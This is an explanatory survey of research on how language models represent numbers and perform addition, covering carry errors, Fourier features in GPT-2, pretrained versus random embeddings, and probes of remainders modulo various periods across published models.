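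Misalignment doesn't arise in the toy models with padded numbers, because each digit place always has the same position. In the larger models, it depends partly on how the tokenizer groups digits. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which seem to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models and Gemma 3 27B most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that every token had three digits.

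The close carry category is broader than the blind spot of the one-layer toy model, because the column totals include incoming carries. A column can total 9 when its digits sum to 8 and it receives a carry, or 10 when its digits sum to 10 and it receives none. These cases make up nearly half of the category in random sums, and a one-digit lookahead would get them right. They are still close to the threshold in Wen and colleagues' account, so errors on them would be evidence for a noisy estimate over a strict one-digit rule. Bie and colleagues do not report these cases separately.

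They tested whether close carry errors occur independently. If they do, a model that fails at each close carry with probability p should get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 15, that is 86%. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often near what independent errors would produce, and Gemma 3 27B matched best. Several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry.

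Carry errors concentrate in columns near the carry threshold, but among those columns they look random. If they are random, a toy model can indicate which columns are risky but not which sums a large model will get wrong. The one-layer toy model would be a poor guide to those specific sums because its own errors depend predictably on the digits.

However, this test cannot rule out a systematic failure. If a model always failed on carries that pass through three or more columns, and only on those, its first errors would still look random, because such carries occur at random places in random sums. Sorting the errors by how many columns the carry passes through would distinguish systematic errors from random ones, as would giving the model the same sum several times.

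Overall accuracy also does not seem to decline as it would if errors were independent. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning switched on, on arithmetic and other repetitive tasks. A formula with the same chance of error at every output token fitted the results poorly. A curve that stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls fitted better, which they explain by small errors that accumulate across a long context. Their formula covers errors of every kind, so it does not contradict the result for close carries alone.

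### Working in writing and with tools

Asking a model to answer immediately tests what it can compute before it writes each digit. If the model writes out its working, it can write down a carry and read it later, much as a toy model does when it writes the digits in reverse order. Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they answer, so the results for these models may reflect both immediate computation and written working. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it made far fewer errors. The remaining errors occurred when it did not use the code or copied the result incorrectly.

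Dalton compared Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's answers with and without written working at successive stages of its training. Probes decoded carries about equally well at an early stage and at the final one, which followed reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Written working significantly improved accuracy only in the final version, by 6.2 percentage points on the sums it finished under both conditions. The earlier versions also benefited more from the final version's working than from their own. The improvement seems to come from what the model writes rather than from a better internal representation of carries.

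Newer models with reasoning do much better on long sums. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested several on 31 October 2026, with 20 sums of each length and a limit of 32,768 output tokens. All five models in the table got every 10-digit and 30-digit sum right.

| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
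| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens on 17 of the 1,000-digit problems and Gemini 4 Argon on 8, so many of the failures were not wrong sums. The errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete answers with 1 to 637 wrong digits. A lost carry could explain a single wrong digit, and misalignment could explain hundreds, but Mohsenvand did not sort the errors by cause.

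## GPT-2 trained on addition with and without pretraining

GPT-J and the one-layer networks that learn modular addition differ in size, tokenizer, task and training data, so any of these could explain a difference in how they add. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers have to train the same network on the same sums, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, did this with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models.

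They concluded that pretraining is crucial because it gives the model periodic number embeddings. Their experiments are good evidence that pretrained embeddings help GPT-2 learn to add, but weaker evidence that a network needs pretraining to learn periodic features. Other experiments have found such features without pretraining.

### The training questions

The main model, GPT-2-XL, has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its tokenizer has a single token for every number up to 520, so the researchers used operands from 0 to 260. They phrased each question with one of five templates, such as "What is the sum of 15 and 93?" or "Put together 15 and 93."

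They then split the questions at random into 80% for training (27,400) and 10% each for validation and testing (3,420 questions each). The total is close to the number of possible pairs if order is ignored, so the test set probably contains few training sums with the operands swapped.

After 50 passes through the training questions, the pretrained GPT-2-XL answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly, missing about nine. It was also trained on sums, whereas the GPT-J and Llama models in earlier sections learned arithmetic only from general training.

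### Slow waves for size, fast waves for remainders

Zhou and colleagues first used the logit lens to see which answer the fine-tuned model would give after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, so the model seems to approximate the sum before it determines the exact digits.

They then measured how much each attention layer and each MLP adds to the logit of every number. For 15 + 93 = 108, some layers mainly favour numbers close to 108, which the researchers call approximation. Others favour every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number, which they call classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 favours numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10.

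A Fourier transform of the logits for the numbers up to 520 separates the two patterns. Wave number k has a period of 520/k. Zhou and colleagues call a wave fast if k is at least 50, or a period of 10.4 or less. Among the fast waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stand out in both the attention layers and the MLPs. (On whole numbers, a wave with period 2.5 repeats every 5.) Only the MLPs also have strong slow waves.

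For 15 + 93, the five largest waves in the final logits are enough to select 108. The table illustrates this with four idealized waves of equal height that all peak at 108.

| Candidate | Period 520 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 109 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
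| 113 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.99 |
| 208 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.35 |

The fast waves easily separate 108 from its neighbours, but they give 118 and 208 the same score as 108. Only the slow wave can separate these three numbers, and if all the waves have equal heights, 118 scores only 0.01 below 108. A real model therefore needs larger slow waves or several of them, and the MLPs in GPT-2-XL have several.

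The slow wave can peak slightly off the answer. If it peaked at 111, the fast waves would still rule out 111, and 108 would be closer to the peak than 98 or 118. Zhou and colleagues found this imprecision when they kept only one wave at a time. With only the wave of period 2, the model got the parity of the answer right 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, it gave the wrong number more than 96% of the time, but its answers clustered around the right one in a bell curve.

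### Filtering out the waves

To test whether the model depends on these waves, the researchers filtered the outputs of its attention layers, its MLPs or both. The filter replaces each output with the closest vector that adds none of the unwanted waves to the number logits. Accuracy without filtering is 99.74%.

| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
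| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors also fit the proposed roles, in which the MLPs mainly supply the size of the answer and attention mainly supplies the remainder. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so it might answer 118 or 208 instead of 108, with the last digit still correct. Without fast waves in attention, every error was smaller than 6.

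This division of labour is not strict. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on its own, but by about 51 points once they are also missing from attention. Removing the slow waves from attention lowers it by less than 1 point on its own, but by about 30 points once they are also missing from the MLPs. In the published version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues add that attention also contributes to the approximation, and they correct a sentence from the earlier version that swapped the roles of the slow and fast waves.

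The filter shows which components write the waves into the logits, but not which ones compute them. An attention head could pass on a remainder computed by an earlier MLP, much as a few late heads in GPT-J write out a sum that comes mainly from the MLPs. If so, the two models differ less than the table suggests.

The waves do not seem to be specific to this model or to these questions. Zhou and colleagues also found them when they wrote the sums in the form "15,93+" and when they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication, although it reached only 74.58% accuracy. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 have similar fast waves without fine-tuning when the prompt contains four worked examples.

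The errors of other models are less informative. Among wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. Among the closed models, the share was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% for PaLM 2. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the closed models also rely on Fourier features, but digit-by-digit addition could produce the same errors.

### Starting from random weights

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on the same questions. They used a higher learning rate and 500 passes through the training data, ten times as many as for the pretrained model. It reached 94.44% accuracy, with about 190 wrong answers on the test set, compared with nine for the pretrained model.

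This network had no prominent fast waves in its number embeddings or logits. All its wrong answers were within 2 of the right one, and many were off by exactly 1. These errors resemble those of the fine-tuned model without fast waves in attention. A network that estimates only the size of a sum will sometimes output 107 or 109 when the answer is 108.

In the fine-tuned model, many layers gradually refined the answer, whereas in the model trained from scratch, the MLP in layer 40 alone determined the prediction.

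An accuracy of 94% is high for a network that only approximates. Kantamneni and Tegmark attributed GPT-J's use of circles to noise in its linear representation of size. GPT-2-XL's result suggests that this kind of representation does not have to be so noisy, and that a network trained only on addition can make it precise enough for most sums of this size.

### Transplanting the embeddings

Zhou and colleagues traced the difference to the token embeddings, which in the pretrained GPT-2-XL already contain strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They tested this in GPT-2-small (12 layers, 124 million parameters). Trained from random weights, it reached only 53.95% test accuracy.

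They then gave the network the token embeddings of the pretrained GPT-2-small and kept them fixed during training. All the other weights started out random. With all five random seeds, this network learned much faster and reached 100% accuracy, while the networks without pretrained embeddings stayed below 60%.

GPT-2-small therefore doesn't need pretrained attention heads or MLPs to learn these sums. It can learn the rest of the procedure from 27,400 examples if it starts with suitable embeddings for the numbers. With random embeddings, it also has to learn the size and digits of every number from those examples, and each number is an operand in only about 210 of them.

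The experiment is less conclusive about which property of the embeddings helps. Besides periodic features, the pretrained vectors contain information about the size of each number, and the transplant also included the vectors for the words in the questions. GPT-2 normally uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible answers, so the transplant probably gave the network pretrained output vectors too.

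Some further controls would help to separate these explanations:

- Removing only the fast waves from the transplanted vectors would test whether the periodic features are responsible.
- Giving each number the vector of a different one would preserve the overall geometry of the embeddings but make the vectors misleading.
- Freezing random embeddings would show whether freezing itself prevents the network from overfitting.

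Zhou and colleagues report none of these. The filter experiments show that the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL depends on its fast waves, which makes the periodic explanation plausible, but they do not test what GPT-2-small learned from the transplant.

### Pretraining and the number of examples

Researchers knew that pretraining helps with addition before they looked inside the model for the reason. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained T5, Google's pretrained text-to-text model, to add numbers of up to 60 digits. They compared it with randomly initialized networks of the same design, and never showed a network the same sum twice. The pretrained versions with 220 million and 3 billion parameters needed about a tenth as many examples as the randomly initialized ones to reach 100% accuracy.

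The networks without pretraining also reached 100%, so here pretraining reduced the amount of data needed but was not essential. With little data, pretraining could still determine whether a network learned to add at all. Nogueira and colleagues trained the 220-million-parameter version on 1,000 sums in each of four number bases, using numbers of up to 15 digits in decimal.

| Base | From random weights | Pretrained |
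|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 99.3% |
| 19 | 0% | 97.6% |

Sums in base 19 are very rare in ordinary text, so T5 can't have succeeded by recalling sums from pretraining. Features with periods 2, 5 and 10 probably don't explain its success either, because adding digits in base 3 or base 19 requires remainders on division by 3 or 19. Pretraining must have helped in some other way, perhaps by teaching the model to match corresponding parts of a text. Something similar could have helped the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, but not GPT-2-small in the transplant experiment, because its attention heads started out random.

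Number notation also affected accuracy. In the base experiments, the researchers marked each digit's place, writing 832 as "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". After 1,000 examples in this notation, the pretrained T5 added numbers of up to 15 digits almost perfectly. With ordinary notation, it got no five-digit sums right. T5's tokenizer splits numbers irregularly, so 132 might become 1 and 32, while 232 becomes 23 and 2. Pretraining did not overcome this problem when there were few examples, but training on 10 million examples reduced the error rate with ordinary notation to 2.1%, even for 30-digit numbers.

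### Number embeddings built by hand

If pretraining helps mainly by providing periodic embeddings, researchers should be able to get the same benefit by constructing them directly. Much the same team as in the GPT-2 experiments tried this the following year. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, replaced the learned vector for each number x with pairs of the form

(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)) for T = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on

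Each digit has one pair, with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on for digits after the decimal point. The embedding of 57, for example, starts with (−0.31, −0.95) for period 10 and (−0.90, −0.43) for period 100. As in pretrained models, the shorter periods help distinguish neighbouring numbers.

Every number is a single token, however long it is. Each pair of values in the network's final vector gives one digit of the answer, determined by the closest of ten points on a circle. The network outputs all the digits at once, so it has to resolve every carry in one pass.

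Zhou and colleagues trained networks with the Llama 3.2 architecture from random weights to add six-digit numbers with three digits after the decimal point. With the constructed embeddings, a network of about 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 examples. With ordinary learned embeddings, it needed 409,600 examples, 64 times as many, whether the numbers were split into single digits or into Llama's usual tokens. Even a one-layer network with 8.3 million parameters reached 97% with the constructed embeddings after 200,000 examples.

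When the researchers replaced the basic period of 10 with 5, accuracy fell from 100% to 1.5%, and with 7 it fell to 3.6%. On a circle with period 5, the digits 2 and 7 occupy the same point, so the network can't distinguish them. Adding periods 2 and 5 to period 10 made no difference to accuracy on these sums. Pretrained models have all three, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shorter periods may make the representation more robust.

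An earlier method, xVal, represents only a number's size, by multiplying one shared vector by the number's value. It got only 0.44% of the decimal sums right, whereas single-digit tokens reached 99.85% in the same comparison. A network can also learn from digits that are not placed on circles. When each digit had its own dimension, so that 567 became (5, 6, 7), the best network reached 99.3% after 100 passes through the data. The circular version exceeded that accuracy after only six. Much of the benefit may therefore come from presenting the digits separately, and some more from placing them on circles.

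These results show that a network can learn exact addition quickly without pretraining if given suitable embeddings. They do not isolate the effect of periodic inputs, because the method also changes the output, and choosing among ten digits at each place may be easier than choosing one token from a large vocabulary. The method may also suit addition better than other tasks. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) points out that addition becomes a simple operation on each circle, but concludes that the encoding does not meet the paper's criteria for a general number format.

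### Periodic features without pretraining

The modular addition networks learn periodic features starting from random weights, but their task is periodic too, so ordinary arithmetic with single-token numbers, as in the GPT-2 experiments, is a better test of whether pretraining is crucial. *2 digit subtraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a one-layer transformer trained from scratch to subtract one number between 0 and 99 from another. The model outputs the sign of the result, then the difference as a single token.

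This network developed both kinds of feature. To compute the difference, one attention head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller one. Each neuron's input is then well described by a linear term plus waves in the two numbers. Replacing the inputs of all the neurons with these formulas barely changed accuracy, from 99.94% to 99.92%. The outputs also resemble those of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, in that some neurons boost broad ranges of answers and others add rapid waves that pick out the exact one.

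The waves have frequencies of 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 cycles per number, or periods of about 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1 rather than 2, 5 and 10. Nothing in the task favours base 10, because the network never sees the digits of a number. Pretraining may therefore affect which periods the waves have more than whether a network learns waves at all.

This is a single network, and it subtracts rather than adds. The accuracy covers all pairs of numbers, including any the network saw in training. The explanation is also incomplete after the neurons' nonlinear step. When the author replaced the neurons' outputs with the expected products of waves, accuracy fell to 19.79%, and recovered to 98.79% only after a correction that made some of these products larger. The author was about 85% confident of having found the algorithm. The periodic features are clear, though, and one example is enough to show that training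 on ordinary arithmetic can produce them without pretraining.

The training setup may explain why GPT-2-XL did not learn them from scratch. In the modular addition networks, learning a general solution depended on weight decay and on the share of possible sums in the training data. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL repeatedly on a fixed set of sums and do not report how their results change with either factor. They also report only one accuracy for GPT-2-XL from scratch, so the five seeds for GPT-2-small are the only evidence of how much the results vary between runs.

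Tokenization may help explain the GPT-2 results. In *Convergent Evolution*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, networks trained on addition from scratch learned periodic features with base-10 periods when numbers were split into several tokens, but not when each number was a single token. The GPT-2 experiments used only single-token numbers, so they compared pretraining with training from scratch in the format where a network is least likely to learn such features without pretraining.

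## How text, tokenization and scale shape number representations

Much of the evidence for periodic features starts from a Fourier spectrum. Researchers measure how strongly a model's vectors for consecutive numbers vary at each period, and find spikes at 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues show that a model can have these spikes even when its vectors do not separate odd numbers from even ones. They then vary the training text, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer to find out when the vectors do separate them.

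### Spikes and readable remainders

Spikes appeared in every examined system that had learned from ordinary text. These systems include transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and older methods such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has spikes at 2, 5 and 10, probably because people prefer round numbers.

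Mod-T separability is a stricter property. It means that a linear probe can read a number's remainder on division by T from its vector. Guessing is right half the time for T = 2 but only a tenth of the time for T = 10, so Fu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 means chance accuracy, 100 means every answer is right, and a negative κ means the probe does worse than chance. For T = 10, a probe that gets 55% of numbers right has a κ of 50.

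In a transformer with about 300 million parameters, κ was 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. An LSTM (an older type of network that passes information from token to token) trained on the same text had clear spikes, but its κ was near 0 for every T.

### What a spike measures

Take the numbers from 0 to N − 1, where T divides N, and group them by their remainder r. Let μᵣ be the average vector of each group and μ the average of all the vectors. The total strength of the waves with periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on is then

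Φ = (N/T) × Σ |μᵣ − μ|²

Φ is large whenever the group averages are far apart, even if the numbers in each group scatter widely around their average. But a probe can recover the remainder only if the groups themselves are distinct.

*Convergent Evolution* proves that a spike is necessary for separability but not sufficient. If Φ is zero, no linear probe can do better than chance, but Φ can be arbitrarily large while even the best linear probe does barely better than chance.

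The first part is slightly too strong. If three even numbers sit at −2, 1 and 1 on a line and three odd numbers all sit at 0, both groups average 0. A cut at 0.5 still classifies five of the six numbers correctly. The statement does hold for logistic regression, the linear probe used in these experiments, because it learns nothing from groups of equal size with equal averages.

The proof of the second part uses an embedding with a single coordinate:

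e(n) = A (n mod T) + B ⌊n/T⌋

Here ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. For T = 10, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the digits before it, so 57 is at position 7A + 5B. The table shows some positions for A = 5 and two values of B.

| Number | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 35.15 | 190 |
| 58 | 40.15 | 195 |
| 60 | 0.18 | 186 |
| 61 | 5.18 | 191 |
| 67 | 35.18 | 221 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |

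With the small B, all the numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between positions 35 and 38 on the line, and those that end in 8 lie between 40 and 43. Nine cuts are enough to separate all ten last digits. With the large B, the number 57 falls between the numbers 60 and 61, and the last digits are mixed together. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, and gets at most about 11% of the numbers right. Yet Φ is 206,250 in both cases, because changing B moves all ten group averages by the same amount.

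Φ does not always correspond to a visible spike. With B = 50, the formula becomes e(n) = 5n, an ordinary number line, and nothing stands out at period 10 even though Φ is still 206,250. With B = 31, there is a spike about 2.6 times as strong as the neighbouring frequencies, so the example does support the conclusion.

This happened with the LSTM. Its Φ for period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but its ratio of between-group to within-group variance was about a hundred times smaller, even in the most favourable direction.

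Similar spectra are therefore weak evidence that two models encode numbers in the same useful way. The similarities that Štefánik and colleagues found between different models' number embeddings could partly reflect how often people write each number. Their probes are better evidence because they recovered the numbers from the models' internal vectors for natural-language text.

### Altering the training text

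To find out which features of text make remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer on different versions of 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They used Llama 3's tokenizer, which has one token for each number from 0 to 999. They altered the training in four ways:

- **Swapping.** They replaced the numbers in each document with a run of numbers from other documents. The sequences of numbers stay realistic but no longer fit the surrounding words.
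- **Isolating.** They left the text unchanged but restricted attention so that each number could interact with nearby words but not with other numbers. In milder versions, two or eight numbers could interact.
- **Shortening.** They cut the text into windows of 2 to 64 tokens.
- **Resampling.** They replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs overall.

| Training condition | κ for T = 10 |
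|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| Up to eight numbers together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Up to two numbers together | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Each number isolated | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled | Chance |

The spikes appeared in every condition, including resampling, so the overall frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. Separability requires more than these frequencies. The model with isolated numbers could learn only from the words around each number, and the model with swapped numbers mainly from other numbers. Each did much better than chance but much worse than the model with the original text, so both sources contribute. The model with two-token windows reached 40.6, so even a single neighbouring token is quite informative. The experiments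 do not show which words or phrases carry the information.

κ can understate what a model's vectors contain. On the original text, it was 63.5 for T = 5, which corresponds to 71% accuracy, while the probe for T = 10 was right 87% of the time. Anyone who knows the last digit also knows the remainder modulo 5, so converting that probe's answers would give at least 87% accuracy for T = 5 too. The direct probe probably does worse because it has to treat digits such as 2 and 7 as one group, even if their vectors lie in different places.

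The difference in training text also affects how easily a model later learns arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with resampled numbers. Readable remainders may be the reason, but resampling also destroys information about the sizes of numbers and any correct sums in the text. Comparing models that differ only in separability would be more conclusive.

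### Why text produces waves

These experiments show that text matters, but they don't explain why it leads to waves in particular. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* explains the waves mathematically for simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often words occur near each other.

How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March therefore have about the same association as June and August. If we write the associations in a 12 × 12 table, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The main directions of variation in such a table are always sines and cosines. The embedding of month i is then proportional to

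(√λ₁ cos(2πi/12), √λ₁ sin(2πi/12), √λ₂ cos(4πi/12), √λ₂ sin(4πi/12), …)

The values λ₁, λ₂ and so on depend on how quickly the association falls as months get further apart. If it falls smoothly, the slowest wave is the strongest, and its sine and cosine form the circle of months.

This also explains why the circle remains when researchers remove all co-occurrences between months. That changes only 144 entries in a table for the whole vocabulary. The seasonal pattern also appears in the entries of many other words, and the more of these seasonal words there are, the less the 144 entries matter.

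Years and ordinary numbers have a beginning and an end, so their embeddings form an open curve instead of a circle. Slow waves give the curve its overall shape, and faster ones add ripples. A linear probe can recover the year from these waves, and using more of them makes it more precise, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. A linear component like the one in GPT-J's helix could therefore come from the waves themselves.

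The smooth decline would make waves steadily weaker as their periods get shorter, so it does not explain the spikes at 2, 5 and 10. A spike at 10 requires numbers ten apart to have something extra in common, as 40 and 50 do when people use both as rough estimates. The theory can allow for such a pattern, but its detailed derivations assume a smooth decline, and its main tests are on months, years and places.

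### Architecture and optimizer

With the original text, changing the architecture or optimizer changed κ but did not remove the spikes. Fu and colleagues compared the transformer with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two recurrent designs newer than the LSTM, and trained each with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW.

| Architecture | κ for T = 10, Muon | κ for T = 10, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
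| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Neither optimizer was better for all three. Attention is also not essential, since both recurrent designs did well.

Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 did not improve it, but adding residual connections, which give it a residual stream like a transformer's, raised κ from chance to 85 for T = 2 and to 39 for T = 10. The residual stream therefore seems to help a network learn useful number embeddings, though it doesn't explain the whole difference between the LSTM and the transformer.

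### Addition from random weights

A network can also learn readable remainders from addition alone, if the numbers span several tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. With both optimizers, the embeddings had sharp spikes and nearly perfect κ for T = 2, 5 and 10.

The reason they give is that splitting a sum into tokens creates wraparound. Consider 123,457 + 234,768 = 358,225. The last tokens add up to 457 + 768 = 1,225, but the output token can only be 225, and the other thousand becomes a carry. The first output token is 123 + 234 + 1 = 358. In general, if aᵢ and bᵢ are the input tokens at place i, counting from the right, and γᵢ is the carry into that place, then the output token is

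cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

The carry is 0 or 1, and is always 0 at the last place, so every output token is the answer to a modular addition problem. The network uses the same vectors to read number tokens and to score possible answers, so these modular addition problems also affect its embeddings.

The comparison task used only sums up to 999, so that each operand and answer was a single token and nothing wrapped around. The network was trained on each of the roughly 500,000 such sums about a thousand times. What it learned varied with the optimizer and the random seed. With Muon, the spikes fell at periods unrelated to base 10. κ stayed near chance for every T in all these runs, including the AdamW run that generalized. A network can therefore learn single-token addition without readable base-10 remainders.

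The researchers also trained networks on six-digit sums with two tokenizers, to separate the effect of tokenization from that of number length. The network with three-digit tokens learned the usual spikes and remainders, but the one with tokens of up to six digits learned neither. This supports the explanation, although the second network also saw far fewer examples of each number because its vocabulary contained up to a million of them.

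Wraparound at 1,000 only partly explains why the periods are 2, 5 and 10. A wave that completes 7 cycles in 1,000 steps also returns to its starting point, and the toy networks that add modulo 113 use frequencies that seem just as arbitrary. Some other factor must favour periods that divide 1,000, especially the short ones.

One possible explanation for the periods of 2, 5 and 10 is how the tokenizer splits numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1234 + 5678 = 6912 into 123 and 4, 567 and 8, and 691 and 2. The last output token is then the sum modulo 10, whereas grouping from the right would make it the sum modulo 1000. If the training data contained many sums like this, they would directly favour periods of 2, 5 and 10. Training a model with numbers grouped from the right would test this explanation.

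### Bases 15 and 16

If the number system determines the periods, changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. The probes were perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for T = 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders of a digit from 0 to 9 modulo 2 and modulo 5 determine the digit, so a network can add each remainder separately and combine the results. For 7 + 8, the sum is odd and divisible by 5, so the last digit must be 5. Base 15 splits in the same way into 3 and 5. This method doesn't work for base 16, because 16 is a power of 2 and can't be split into smaller factors that have no common divisor above 1.

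The theorem fits the results in all three bases but does not explain them well. A network could still use parity in base 16, even though the theorem does not split 16 into smaller factors, because whether a digit of the answer is odd depends only on the parity of the two digits and the carry. For the three-digit tokens in the main experiments, the theorem would split 1,000 into 8 and 125, not 2 and 5.

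Research on modular addition also counts against a strict version of the explanation. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) initially hypothesized that networks use the Chinese remainder theorem when the modulus allows it. Their networks trained with modulus 66 did tend to learn frequencies that divide 66. At frequency 11, for example, all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 share one point on the circle. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't sort numbers into exact groups.

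McCracken and colleagues also trained networks with prime moduli and with powers of 2. All of them learned waves, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whatever its factors. A network can therefore learn periodic features even when the modulus lacks suitable factors, and the arbitrary frequencies in base 16 may be such features. Around a circle with an odd frequency, the numbers from 0 to 15 alternate between odd and even, so a linear probe could not read their parity from it.

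*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes two-layer networks that add pairs of remainders, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5, a task equivalent to addition modulo 15. Each neuron converged to a single frequency, and the neurons were spread evenly over all 14 possible frequencies. Two of these frequencies depend only on the remainder modulo 3, and four depend only on the remainder modulo 5. The other eight depend on both, so more than half the neurons did not process the two remainders separately.

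Transformers may be more selective than these small networks. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks with one hidden layer keep every frequency unless they have trained embeddings, and deeper networks keep only a few. This selectivity, combined with a bias toward frequencies that divide the modulus, could explain the results for bases 10 and 15, but not why the base-16 network ignored parity. Testing more seeds and other bases, such as 8, 9 and 14, would help show whether the factors of the base are responsible.

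### What pretraining adds

Zhou and colleagues concluded that pretraining is crucial for Fourier features. The nine-digit results narrow that conclusion, but it still holds for base-10 periods when every number is a single token, because the sums do not favour those periods and pretrained embeddings supply them.

On the pretrained embeddings that Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2-small, the probes reach a κ of 99.4 for T = 2, 98.5 for T = 5 and 99.9 for T = 10. So besides having spikes in their spectrum, these embeddings let a linear classifier read a number's last digit almost perfectly. This makes it more plausible that the benefit came from the periodic features, although the embeddings also contained information about the numbers' size.

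### Remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9

Fu and colleagues applied the same probes to eight published models. For T = 2, 5 and 10, κ was at least 98 in all of them, from the smallest GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 5,000 times as large. The models differed much more on other remainders.

| Model | Parameters | T = 3 | T = 7 | T = 9 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
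| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7 billion | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

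A number's remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 depend only on its last digit, while those modulo 3, 7 and 9 depend on all its digits. A model that represented each digit separately, as Levy and Geva describe, should therefore do well for T = 2, 5 and 10 and poorly for T = 3, 7 and 9. High scores for T = 3, 7 and 9 suggest that a model has also learned features of the number as a whole, such as waves with those periods.

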